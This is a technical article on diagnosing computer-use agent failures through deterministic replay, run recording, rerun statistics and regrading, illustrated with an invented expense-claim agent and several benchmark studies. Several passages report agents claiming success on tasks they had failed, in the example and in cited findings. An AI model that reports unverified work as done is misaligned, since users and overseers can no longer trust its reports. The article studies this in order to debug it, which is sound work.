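# Reproducing and diagnosing computer-use agent failures with deterministic replay

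## How computer-use agents work and why their failures are hard to repeat

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software through its graphical interface. It receives screenshots and responds with mouse clicks and keystrokes to do tasks such as filling in forms, editing spreadsheets and searching websites. When an agent fails, the failure may not recur when a developer runs the same task again with the same model. If the developer can't reproduce the failure, they mostly have to guess at its cause.

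Deterministic replay is one way to make a failure repeatable. A tool records every outside input to a run, then reruns it with the recorded inputs instead of new ones, so that the failure happens on demand. Programmers have long debugged ordinary software this way. Deterministic simulation testing goes further by running a whole system in an artificial environment where a single number, the seed, determines every random choice. Researchers who study flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on unchanged code, have approached the same problem through measurement. Most work applying these ideas to agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

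### The agent loop

The harness is the program that runs the agent on a task, connecting the model to the computer. It sends the model the user's instruction and a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as a left click at a given pixel. The harness carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model replies with plain text instead of an action or the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds. Anthropic's developer documentation page, *Computer use tool*, and OpenAI's guide describe the same cycle. A run's trajectory is its sequence of screenshots, replies and actions.

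Current models often return several actions at once. One reply may contain a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot, which the harness executes in that order. This saves a round trip, but the harness types into whatever the click selected, without the model first seeing the result. OpenAI recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts, which can combine clicks with loops and conditions.

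*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) became the standard benchmark for desktop agents. It has 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux, each run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. A configuration file specifies the snapshot to start from (a saved copy of the machine's state), the files to download and the programs to open. The agent then works from screenshots, sometimes with a text description of the on-screen elements. The run ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or when it reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the first experiments.

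A grader, which can be a script, a model or a person, then decides whether the finished run succeeded. In OSWorld, it is a script written for the task that fetches a file or setting from the machine and compares it with what the task called for. The script checks only the end state, so an agent that reaches the target by an unexpected route still passes, as the research group Epoch AI notes in a review of the benchmark. A failing grade therefore doesn't show where the run went wrong. To address this, *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) uses more than 2,800 intermediate subgoals for about 300 tasks.

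Scores have risen quickly. The best model in the 2024 paper completed 12.24% of the tasks, while the top entry in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official table for a repaired version of the benchmark, stands at 90.2%. Scores are much lower on longer tasks. The benchmark's successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), has 108 tasks that took one leading model an average of 318 tool calls each, compared with about 30 for the original. The best agent tested completed 20.6% of them.

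### An expense claim that loses its hotel bill

In an invented example, an agent has to file an expense claim with two items, a taxi fare and a hotel bill, in a company's web form. It takes 12 steps, each consisting of one screenshot, one model reply and one action. By the end of step 6, it has typed the hotel bill into a side panel. The screenshot for step 7 shows that panel with its "Save item" button, and the model replies with a click on it.

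Meanwhile, a dialog appears 0.4 seconds after the screenshot, warning that the session is about to expire and offering to keep the user signed in or discard unsaved changes. The harness sends the click 2.1 seconds after the screenshot, and it lands on "Discard". The panel closes, just as it would after a save, and the list of saved items is out of view further down the page. So the agent carries on, submits the claim at step 12 and reports success. The grader, a script that reads the expense database, finds a taxi fare and no hotel bill.

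The developer runs the task ten times, and three runs fail. In the other seven, either the dialog appears early enough to be in a screenshot and the agent dismisses it, or it appears when the agent's pending click does no harm. Anyone who reruns the task once to see the bug has a seven in ten chance of missing it.

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), a study of attacks that exploit the delay between screenshot and click, reports a mean delay of 6.51 seconds, though on only ten OSWorld tasks. OpenAI's sample code checks again just before clicking that the target is still under the pointer. The harness for *OSWorld 2.0* takes the common precaution of waiting three seconds after every action, which lets a page settle before the next screenshot but doesn't help with a dialog that appears after that screenshot.

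The false report of success is also realistic. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes its actions worked without checking. In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested agents on 52 office tasks. The top agents scored 98%, but the agents that lost points usually still reported the work as done.

Agents do not usually fail because of late dialogs, however. In *CUADebug*, an anonymous conference submission, annotators traced 184 failed OSWorld runs to their causes. They attributed 110 to faulty reasoning or control of the task and only 13 to the environment or tools, a category that includes timing failures, unexpected dialogs, resource limits and other faults. The expense claim is a useful example because the model's click was correct for the screenshot it had, so reading the model's reasoning will not reveal the bug.

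### Where chance enters

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran one strong agent ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times. The same agent, given the same instruction, therefore sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on about 42% of the tasks.

Variation of this kind comes in at the boundaries of a run, the points where something the harness does not determine enters it, such as a model reply, a screenshot or a clock reading. The main sources are these:

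- Token sampling. The model writes its reply in tokens (words or pieces of words) and draws each at random from a probability distribution, so the same screenshot can lead to a different click, or to the same click after a longer wait. The example involves this indirectly: the length of the replies in steps 1 to 6 helps to decide how far the run has got when the dialog appears.
- Inference arithmetic. Even with sampling switched off, a server may round its sums differently depending on which other requests it processes in the same batch, and a tiny difference can tip the choice of a token. In the example this could matter only as sampling does, by changing the replies.
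- Screen timing. Windows and pages load at their own speed. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), an account by the benchmark's maintainers of its repair, the office program LibreOffice could take a minute to open on a freshly started cloud machine, and some setup scripts pressed keys before the document was ready. This is the immediate cause of the failure in the example.
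- Clocks. Session timers, expiry dates and instructions such as "next weekend" make a run depend on when it happens. The example involves a clock, since a session timer triggers the dialog.
- Live websites. Sites change their layout, refuse automated visitors or put up a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks rely on live data from the internet. The example does not involve this, because the company's test site serves the same pages in every run.
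- Hidden random generators. Applications and operating systems draw random numbers of their own, for identifiers, shuffled lists or the delay before a retry, and the harness never sees the draw. The example has none that matters.
- The grader. A verdict can change between runs if the script fetches live values at grading time, as some OSWorld scripts do, or if a model does the grading. In the example the script reads a database, and its verdict is right.

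A grader can also be wrong in the same way every time. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. In 16 of them the grader had rejected an acceptable result, and in 7 the task was broken. Checking for these errors first can save a day spent replaying a run that was wrongly scored as a failure.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested how much of the variation between runs comes from sampling by switching it off for three smaller models and removing the effect of batching on the arithmetic. If nothing else varied, each task would always pass or always fail, and the average success rate would equal the share of tasks solved on every run. The two figures still differed. OpenCUA, for example, had an average success rate of 25.9% but solved only 18.0% of tasks on all three runs. Either something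 outside the model still varied or some randomness remained inside it. Small visual differences may be enough to change the outcome. Claude solved 61.2% of tasks on all three runs, but only 55.7% when two of the runs used desktops with purely cosmetic changes.

Screen timing is also awkward to model mathematically. Xie and colleagues model a task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent sees part of the computer's state and acts, and a transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* maps the old state and the action to a new state. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues make the function random, so it gives a probability distribution over new states. In both versions the state changes only when the agent acts, but the dialog in the expense form appears between an observation and the action based on it.

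*One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) addresses this case by distinguishing the times at which the environment changes, the agent observes, the agent decides and the application receives the action. In one of its tests, an agent must click a moving balloon. The agent picks the right position for the image it received, but the click misses by 84 pixels because the balloon has moved. In step 7 of the expense claim, the screenshot is taken at 0 seconds, the dialog appears at 0.4 and the click comes at 2.1, with the decision made sometime before the click. An ordinary log that numbers the steps and stores one screenshot for each would contain none of these times and no picture of the dialog.

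Longer runs make these problems worse. If each step independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mishap like the late dialog, a 12-step run has at least one about 1.2% of the time, and a 318-step run about 27% of the time.

### What it means to reproduce a failure

In the strictest sense, reproducing a failure means repeating every screenshot, reply and action in order, so that at step 7 the dialog again appears between the screenshot and the click. A developer needs this, or something close to it, to find the cause, because they want to stop at step 7 and look at the screen as it was.

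A looser meaning requires only the same final result, so any run that again leaves the claim without its hotel bill counts. That is enough to convince a colleague that the failure can happen, or to have another grader look at the same outcome, but it is weak evidence about the cause. In another run, the bill might be missing because the agent never opened the side panel, and the database would look the same. The mistake can also happen long before it becomes visible. *CUADebug* describes an agent that was told to turn faint slide numbers red but selected the frame around the number instead of the text. The agent went on formatting for many steps before the number's unchanged colour showed that anything was wrong.

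Others mean the same failure rate, here about three runs in ten over many reruns (fresh executions with nothing taken from a recording). The rate is needed to compare two agents or to decide whether a fix helps in ordinary use. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues similarly define reliability as the probability that all *k* repeated runs of a task succeed, written pass^k in the literature. Exact replay cannot measure the rate, because a faithful replay of the bad expense claim fails every time. Knowing the rate also does not help anyone find step 7.

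Xie and colleagues call OSWorld's evaluation reproducible in a weaker sense than any of these. Each run of a task starts from the same prepared state and is graded by the same script, but what happens in between can vary. Even the fixed parts needed upkeep. XLANG Lab reports that about ten people spent roughly two months working through more than 300 reported problems.

In the literature on agents, "record and replay" can also mean reusing successful behaviour. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) borrows the phrase from debugging for a system called AgentRR, which records a person or an agent completing a task, summarises the recording into an "experience", and uses that to guide later runs of similar tasks. An experience may be a concrete list of clicks or a general procedure, and it comes with check functions that test whether the new run is staying within safe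 limits. One intended use is to let a large model work out a task once so that a small, cheap model can repeat it. For the expense form, AgentRR would start from one of the seven good runs and try to get next month's claim through, adapting wherever the form had changed. A debugging replay would start from one of the three bad runs, where any adaptation could make the bug disappear.

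## Recording a run so that it can be replayed

To repeat one of the three bad expense runs exactly, a developer needs a record made during the run. The harness is an ordinary program, so it will do the same things again if it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs in the same order. A recorder therefore has to save only the inputs that the harness does not determine, and a replay can recompute the rest. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies this principle to agents by treating the model's reply as an input that has to come from the recording.

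Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a tool that records agents at their boundaries, and they call each passage through a boundary a crossing. Let *h*ₖ be the state of the harness after *k* crossings, *x*ₖ the input that arrived at crossing *k*, and *f* the harness's code. Then

*h*ₖ = *f*(*h*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ)

and anyone who has *h*₀, *f* and the list *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ can work out every request and every click in the run.

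*Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on debugging multi-agent systems, lists the conditions for replaying a run. The task, starting state, code and configuration must stay fixed, and the code must be deterministic given its inputs. The recorder must capture every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state. Before using a recorded result, the replay must check that it belongs at that point. The model doesn't have to be deterministic, and network delays and clock times don't have to match the original run. These conditions are enough when the replay feeds stored screenshots to the harness, but reproducing the dialog on a real screen also requires the original timing.

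### What the record contains

For step 7 of the expense claim, a full record would have these entries:

| Entry | Content in step 7 |
|---|---|
| Exact request | The instruction, the conversation so far, the tool definitions and the bytes of the screenshot |
| Model and settings | The model name in the request, the version the server reported back, the temperature and any seed |
| Raw reply | The model's full output, including the call for a click |
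| Parsed action | Left click at x = 912, y = 640 |
| Screenshots | The one the model saw and one from just after the click |
| Times | Screenshot at 0 seconds, reply at 2.0, click at 2.1 |
| Clock readings and random draws | Today's date, which the harness puts in the prompt; no random draws |

Once per run, the harness also stores the starting snapshot, the screen size, the versions of the harness, browser and operating system, and the machine's final state.

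Some of these entries are deliberately redundant. A replay can recompute the request and the parsed action, and comparing them with the stored versions shows whether the recorder missed an input. The record should also include both the raw reply and the parsed action because the code that converts one to the other can be wrong. Many harnesses shrink a screenshot before sending it and then scale the model's coordinates back up, so a scaling error can put a correct click in the wrong place. For the same reason, the record needs both the original screenshot and the image bytes that the model received.

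*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends storing both the sampling settings the developer requested and those sent to the provider, since software in between can drop or change a setting.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, new emails and chat messages arrive while the agent is working, and a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the agent's questions. A recorder has to save the messages with their arrival times and treat the simulated user as a second model, saving its requests and replies. Claude also does the grading for 11.53% of the total score, so the recorder should save those requests and replies too.

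The recording includes the final state of the machine so that the run can be regraded if the grader turns out to be wrong. For the expense claim, a copy of the expense database would probably be enough, but a copy of the whole disk is safer because a better grader might check places the first one didn't, and OSWorld 2.0 tasks average 27 checkpoints each. Some regrading also needs material from the middle of the run. Dong, who scores subgoals along the way, gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld, where only the end state counts.

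### Why the dialog is missing from an ordinary log

Many logs keep only the screenshots sent to the model. In the expense claim, the harness takes the step 7 screenshot before the dialog appears and the step 8 screenshot after the page has settled, when both the dialog and the panel are gone. The step looks like a successful save to a developer reading this log.

If the dialog takes 0.3 seconds to fade out after the click, a screenshot at 2.2 seconds would show the warning half faded, with the pointer over "Discard", and the developer would see the problem at once. Some dialogs disappear faster than a harness can take a screenshot. To capture those, the harness has to take another screenshot immediately before it sends the click, or record the screen throughout the run.

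### Harness, browser or whole machine

Recording adds the least overhead at the harness's own calls. Chawla and Koul have the developer mark each boundary function with a one-line annotation, and their tool saves the input and output of every call to those functions in what they call an envelope. For text, this added only 23 microseconds per call in their tests. DBOS's *Observability & Reproducibility* describes a similar approach for long-running workflows, in which the software saves the outcome of each step and a developer can restart the workflow from any completed step.

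However, an envelope doesn't record the work done inside the boundary. If the function also reads a clock or a database, its output depends on something not in the envelope. If the developer forgot to mark a call, it runs live during the replay, with no warning. In the expense claim, a record at this level with the extra screenshot would show the dialog but not what triggered it.

Recording inside the browser can fill in part of that. It can capture the structure of the page before and after each action, error messages, and every network request with its response. For the expense claim, the network log would show that no request to save the hotel bill left the browser, which rules out a fault in the database. With the right tools, a replay can also use the recorded traffic in place of the live site. But a browser recording would not include a pop-up from another desktop program, and OSWorld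 2.0 tasks involve 2.44 applications or services on average, including programs such as LibreOffice and GIMP. Recording also slows the browser down.

A recorder underneath the whole machine can capture everything on it, including session timers and hidden random generators. It can save snapshots or, like the debugger rr, log a program's inputs. A snapshot contains the state at one moment but not the events that led to it. Neither method covers the model or the company's server if they run elsewhere. Snapshots are also large. OSWorld 2.0 runs by default on an Amazon t3.2xlarge cloud machine with 32 GB of memory, so a full memory image after each of 318 actions would take about 10 terabytes, though tools that save only the changes need much less.

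For most teams, a reasonable default is to record every harness call, add a browser recording for web tasks, and take a machine snapshot only at the start and end of the run.

### Finding the right entry and checking it

During a replay, each crossing has to receive the entry recorded for it. Chawla and Koul label entries by boundary name and occurrence number, so three passes through a boundary called "agent" become agent[1], agent[2] and agent[3]. In the expense claim, step 7 would use screenshot[7] and model[7]. The images from just after each click should have their own name, such as after_click[7], so that they don't change the numbering of the other screenshots.

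If a new version of the harness takes one screenshot too many, the recording has no entry for it and the replay stops with an error. But counting doesn't catch two different boundaries swapping places, because each is still crossed the right number of times. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that their check misses this. A counter would also return the seventh recorded reply even if the seventh request had changed completely.

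*The Log is the Agent* (2026) finds entries by their content instead. It computes a hash of each request, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the request changes, and returns the reply stored under the same hash. If the harness sends the same request twice, for example after a timeout, the hash can't distinguish the two copies, even though their replies may differ. *Repair or Resample?* returns a recorded result only if both the position and the request match.

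Requests often contain meaningless fields that change every time, such as request numbers. If these fields were included in the comparison, every request in a replay would appear to be different. The usual remedy is to normalise each request by removing or standardising them before computing the hash.

It's easy to normalise so much that the hash check misses real differences. Suppose the recorder didn't save the date that the harness put in the prompt. The replay reads today's date, the hashes differ, and the developer learns that the recorder missed a clock reading. If normalising had blanked out all dates, the replay would have continued with the wrong date. *The Log is the Agent* describes a related case in which code that reads the real clock passes the system's permissive replay mode but fails the strict one, which identifies the event responsible. Chawla and Koul remove volatile fields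 before storing anything, but for computer use it seems safer to keep the original values and blank them only in the copy used for the hash, because a time on the screen may turn out to be the cause of the failure.

A hash shows that two requests differ but not how, so the record should keep the normalised text too. The replay also needs a rule for requests that don't match any in the record. *Replayable Financial Agents* points out that a fixed list of responses is not enough if the agent asks a different question. When the aim is to reproduce a failure exactly, the replay should stop at the unmatched request.

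### Taking secrets out

The screenshots of the expense claim show an employee's name, a hotel bill and perhaps part of a card number. The request headers contain the API key for the model service. The browser traffic contains the cookie that keeps the user signed in, and anyone with a copy could use it until it expires.

Recordings also tend to spread. Chawla and Koul want teams to commit them to the code repository, where old versions remain available after someone deletes the file, so their tool removes secrets before it writes anything to disk. BrowserTrace's *Debug custom computer-use agents with browser state and model I/O* describes a viewing tool that instead keeps the full recording on the developer's machine and can remove sensitive content when the developer exports a copy. Someone could still share the unredacted original by accident.

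Redaction can break a replay. If the recorder replaces every secret with the same word, two different accounts become indistinguishable, so each secret needs its own placeholder, such as CARD_1. The recorder should compute its hashes after redacting, and the replay should redact in the same way before it compares anything. Screenshots are harder. Once the recorder has painted over a card number, the stored image differs from the one the model saw, so sending it to the model again is a slightly different test. Test accounts with invented data avoid most of these problems, but they don't help with a failure that happened to a real user.

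### How much space a run takes

Screenshots take up most of the space in a harness-level record. The sizes below assume 0.5 MB for each compressed full-screen image, with one image for each model reply and one after each action.

| Run | Replies | Actions | Images | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense claim | 12 | 12 | 24 | 12 MB |
| First OSWorld, typical task | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 MB |
| OSWorld 2.0, one action per reply | 318 | 318 | 636 | 318 MB |
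| OSWorld 2.0, several actions per reply | 161 | 597 | 758 | 379 MB |

The OSWorld 2.0 rows use the benchmark paper's averages for Claude Opus 4.7, counting each tool call as an action. When the model could batch its actions, it averaged nearly four per reply, so a log of only the screenshots sent to the model would have missed most of the intermediate screens. Text takes up little space by comparison, since Opus 4.7 wrote about 150,000 tokens per task, or roughly 0.6 MB.

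Many harnesses resend the whole conversation with every request, so the first request contains one screenshot, the second contains two, and the last contains 318. Saving each request in full would store 1 + 2 + … + 318 = 50,721 images, or about 25 GB. To avoid this duplication, the recorder can store each image once, under its hash, and put only the hash in the saved request.

Storing a 318 MB record costs less than one cent a month at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte. The run itself cost about $36 in the benchmark's tests. Nobody knows in advance which runs will fail, so it makes sense to record all of them and delete the uninteresting ones later.

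These lengths will change as agents improve. The agent with the 20.6% completion rate in the June 2026 paper scored 54.8% with partial credit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at roughly 75 minutes. Full-completion and partial-credit scores differ so much on this benchmark that only scores of the same kind are comparable.

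Forty minutes of screen video at one megabit per second would take up 300 MB, about as much as the screenshots, and the video would have a good chance of catching the dialog. But video compression alters the pixels, so the frames can't replace the exact images that the model received.

### Why an ordinary trace is not enough

Many teams already collect traces, which are logs of what a program did. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for traces, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies what a trace of a model call should include. It has fields for the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the seed and the number of tokens. By default, though, the trace leaves out the instructions, the messages to the model and the model's replies, because they are large and often sensitive. The arguments and results of tool calls are also optional.

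A developer can switch all of this on, but the tracing software may still shorten long messages. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the trace, though it had not yet settled on a common format for those references. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page now points to a separate repository, so the details may have changed.

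Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers from code, records much more of the page. For each action, it saves a snapshot of the page before the action, at the moment of input and afterward, according to its *Trace viewer* documentation. The middle snapshot marks the exact position of the click. If the expense-form harness used Playwright to click, this snapshot should show the pointer on "Discard". The trace also includes console messages, network requests with their full contents, and a film strip of screenshots.

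This is excellent for finding out what happened on the page, but the snapshots are only for viewing, so clicking "Save item" in one doesn't save anything. The trace also lacks the model's requests and replies unless the harness adds them. A developer with both kinds of trace would still have to align the two sets of timestamps, and would have no record of the harness's random draws or the machine's final state.

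Playwright normally starts recording only when it retries a failed test, so the trace doesn't cover the run that failed. In the expense example, the retry would succeed seven times in ten, so the developer would usually get a trace of a successful run. The "retain-on-failure" setting solves this by recording every run and keeping only the traces of failed ones.

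## Repeating the task and rechecking the grade

Before replaying a recording of a failed run, a developer should do two simpler checks. Rerunning the task shows whether the failure happens often enough to catch without a replay. Grading the saved end state again, and reading the trajectory alongside the verdict, shows whether the agent failed at all.

### How many reruns to make

Suppose a task fails with probability *p* on every run and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* reruns all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives

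*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up to a whole number. For the expense claim, where *p* is about 0.3, the formula gives 8.4, so nine reruns are enough. A failure that occurs in 2% of runs needs 149.

Whether a team can afford that depends on the task. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the speed and cost of many agents on identical virtual machines. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra averaged 914 seconds and $7.39 per OSWorld 2.0 task. At those rates, nine reruns take a little over two hours and cost $67, while 149 take 38 hours and cost about $1,100. Running the 149 in parallel on 50 machines, the number XLANG Lab's cloud setup for OSWorld supports, would take about 45 minutes at the same cost.

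Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate used in the formula. For three failures in ten, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for a proportion, runs from 11% to 60%. If the true rate is 11%, the developer needs 26 reruns, so it makes sense to plan for more than nine. The runs also may not be independent. If the company's server is slow only on Monday mornings, nine reruns on a Tuesday night could all succeed.

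When every rerun succeeds, the same equation gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 30 clean reruns, the failure rate is probably below 10%. The approximation is slightly high for small *n*. After ten clean reruns it gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%, so ten successes in a row are weak evidence that a bug is gone.

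Comparing two agents by their average results usually takes far more runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program for predicting flight delays. They ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. When they compared combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling them apart reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Their task has a continuous score, so these numbers don't transfer directly to tasks that an agent passes or fails. But they also cite work by Bjarnason and colleagues on a 500-task coding benchmark, where an agent's pass rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of ten runs was used.

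### pass@k and pass^k

The counterpart of pass^k, the probability that all *k* runs succeed, is pass@k, the probability that at least one does. Both are averages over tasks. If a task succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, the usual estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The first formula counts the groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. The second subtracts the groups in which every run failed.

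The expense claim succeeded in seven of ten runs. Those runs can form 120 different groups of three. All three runs succeeded in 35 of the groups, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. All three failed in only one group, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. The table adds two more invented tasks, one that always succeeds and one that never does.

| Task | Successes in 10 runs | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^10 | pass@3 | pass@10 |
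|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a file | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Expense claim | 7 | 70% | 29% | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Edit a chart | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 57% | 43% | 33% | 66% | 67% |

When *k* = 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate. As *k* grows, they move apart only because of tasks like the expense claim, which sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. Replay is most useful for these tasks. The chart task fails every time, so a developer can study the failure by running it again.

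### How steady agents are

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used Agent S3, a harness running GPT-5, in their ten-run OSWorld experiment. The agent's pass@10 was about 78% and its pass^10 about 36%.

The researchers then tested several possible causes separately, running each task three times per condition. They switched off sampling (using batch-invariant inference to remove the effect of batching), made purely cosmetic changes to the desktop, and clarified the instructions. The table shows pass^3 for each condition.

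| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| No sampling | OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% |
| No sampling | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% |
| Cosmetic changes | GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Cosmetic changes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| Cosmetic changes | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 45.4% | 57.6% |
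| Clearer instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Clearer instructions | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Switching off sampling made two models steadier and raised their average success rates, but it made Qwen less steady and lowered its average from 32.9% to 29.3%. The paper's preferred explanation is that some randomness helps an agent adapt when the screen differs slightly from the expected one. The researchers also made each model write a plan once and follow it in every run. This undid most of Qwen's loss but gave little improvement over ordinary sampling.

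The cosmetic test changed the wallpaper, cursor size, icon theme, dock position and time zone. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. The time zone is an odd inclusion because changing it can change the computer's date, and some OSWorld tasks involve dates. Keeping it fixed would help a developer tell whether a failure depends on appearance.

Clearer instructions had the largest effect of the three for GPT-5. To write them, the researchers showed a model the grader's code and asked it to add whatever the grader checked but the instruction left out. Of the 361 rewrites, people then corrected 20 that had made the task impossible and five that had made it trivial. In a separate test, the agent could try again up to five times after a failure. Kimi's pass^3 rose from 35.7% to 49.6% when the agent was told only that it had failed, and to 63.4% when a simulated user explained what was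 wrong.

Some of this improvement came from telling the agent about quirks of the grader. One task was to find the addresses of five self-service machines, but the grader accepted exactly three. The agent failed all three runs with the original instruction and succeeded in all three when the instruction was rewritten to specify three addresses. Another task was to make Times New Roman the default font. The agent changed the default for the open document, which was a reasonable reading, but the grader checked the default for all documents. An agent whose reading varies between runs will look unreliable even if it carries out both readings perfectly.

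Aggarwal and colleagues got much steadier results. They ran GPT-6 Astra, at low reasoning effort, five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It received full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on two tasks, and in no runs on six. Pass^5 was therefore 84% and pass@5 was 88%, with mixed results on only 4% of the tasks.

Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ComponentBench*, tested agents on individual parts of web pages, such as date pickers and sliders. They ran 278 of these short tasks twice with each of eight combinations of model and interface. Pass rates moved by at most 1.4 percentage points between runs, but the results of individual tasks changed more than that. When GPT-5 mini worked only from screenshots, its pass rate was 52.5% in both runs, yet 48 tasks (17.3%) changed result, 24 in each direction. For Gemini 3 Flash, which could also read the structure of the page, only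 2.5% changed.

The three studies differ partly because they used different numbers of runs. A task that an agent solves 90% of the time will show mixed results in 18% of two-run experiments, 41% of five-run experiments and 65% of ten-run experiments. But the number of runs can't explain all of the difference, since GPT-5 in Agent S3 dropped 12 points between pass^1 and pass^3, from 57.6% to 45.4%, while GPT-6 Astra dropped only three points between pass^1 and pass^5, from 87.2% to 84%.

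Astra is a much stronger model, which is probably the main reason. A stronger agent faces fewer close decisions that chance could change. The tasks were also different. Three reviewers removed every OSWorld task that depended on a live public website, and the 50 tasks came from the remaining 295 of 369. The platform also reruns a task when the infrastructure fails, so the results exclude those failures.

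Aggarwal and colleagues also fixed how their machines handle input. They built a test application that records the keystrokes and clicks it receives, then ran 94 kinds of action through a widely used setup, and 11 went wrong. For example, the setup typed ">" when asked for "<" and dropped accented letters. Fixing such bugs raises scores, but it probably does less to make results consistent across runs, because the same actions fail every time. The bugs cause mixed results only if the agent sometimes avoids those actions.

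The same experiment suggests that screen timing still matters for a strong agent. The normal setup takes two to three seconds to carry out an action and return a screenshot. The researchers built a faster one that takes 2 to 28 milliseconds, so it often captures the screen before the application has finished responding. With the faster setup, the number of tasks with mixed results rose from two to five out of 50. The difference is small, but both setups used the same model and tasks.

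Runs that get the same grade can still differ. In one spreadsheet task, all five Astra runs received full credit, but they took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 rounds of actions. The longest entered a formula separately for successive rows, and the shortest filled the whole column at once. A developer who needs to see the exact screen at step 7 can't count on a rerun to produce it, even for a task that always gets the same grade.

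### What software teams learned about flaky tests

Software teams have used reruns for years to find flaky tests. The simplest detector runs a test many times on unchanged code and flags it if the results differ, and the same arithmetic applies to repeated agent runs.

John Micco reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, a 2016 post on Google's testing blog, that about 1.5% of all test runs at the company gave a flaky result and almost 16% of its tests had some level of flakiness. When a test that had been passing began to fail, a flaky test was involved 84% of the time. If developers learn that most new failures are noise, they start to ignore them, including the real ones.

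In *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Study of Flaky Tests*, Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020) traced 245 flaky tests in Java projects back through their history and found that 184 of them (75%) were flaky when first added. Checking tests when they were new or directly modified would have caught 85%. The rest became flaky because of changes elsewhere.

This suggests running each new agent task perhaps ten or twenty times before relying on it, and again whenever someone edits it. The remaining 15% may well be a larger share for agents, since the model, the websites and the applications can all change without anyone touching the task, so repeating a sample of old tasks from time to time is also worthwhile.

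A team can quarantine a flaky test so that it still runs but its failures no longer block a release. Google's system did this automatically for tests that flaked too often and filed a bug report for each. XLANG Lab took a milder step in OSWorld by adding a field that marks tasks whose environment is likely to change. Micco warns that quarantine can hide a real race condition, a fault that depends on which of two events happens first. The late dialog in the expense claim is a race condition, and quarantining the task as flaky would remove the only warning that employees may be losing their hotel bills.

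Automatic retries carry the same danger. Google let developers mark a test as flaky so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. Under that rule, the expense task would report a failure only 2.7% of the time (0.3³), even though three in ten real claims would still go wrong. A retry could also claim the taxi fare twice, because the failed run has already submitted a claim for it.

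Retries are still useful when the cause of a failure is clearly outside the agent, such as a virtual machine that never started. The safe approach is to save every attempt's result and recording, and to report second-attempt successes separately from first-attempt ones. A vague error such as a timeout needs particular care, because it could come from a broken machine or from an agent that clicked the wrong thing and waited for a page that would never load.

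### Grading the same run again

For the second check, the developer reruns the grader, but not the agent, on the final machine state saved in the recording. Each run should start from a fresh copy of that state, because a grader may change it by saving a file or closing a program.

If the verdict changes, the problem is in the grader or in something it reads from outside the saved state. A script that only reads a database normally gives the same verdict every time, so one or two repeats are enough. A model that grades screenshots may need more. If its verdict differs 10% of the time, the formula gives 29 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, but each repeat costs far less than running the agent again.

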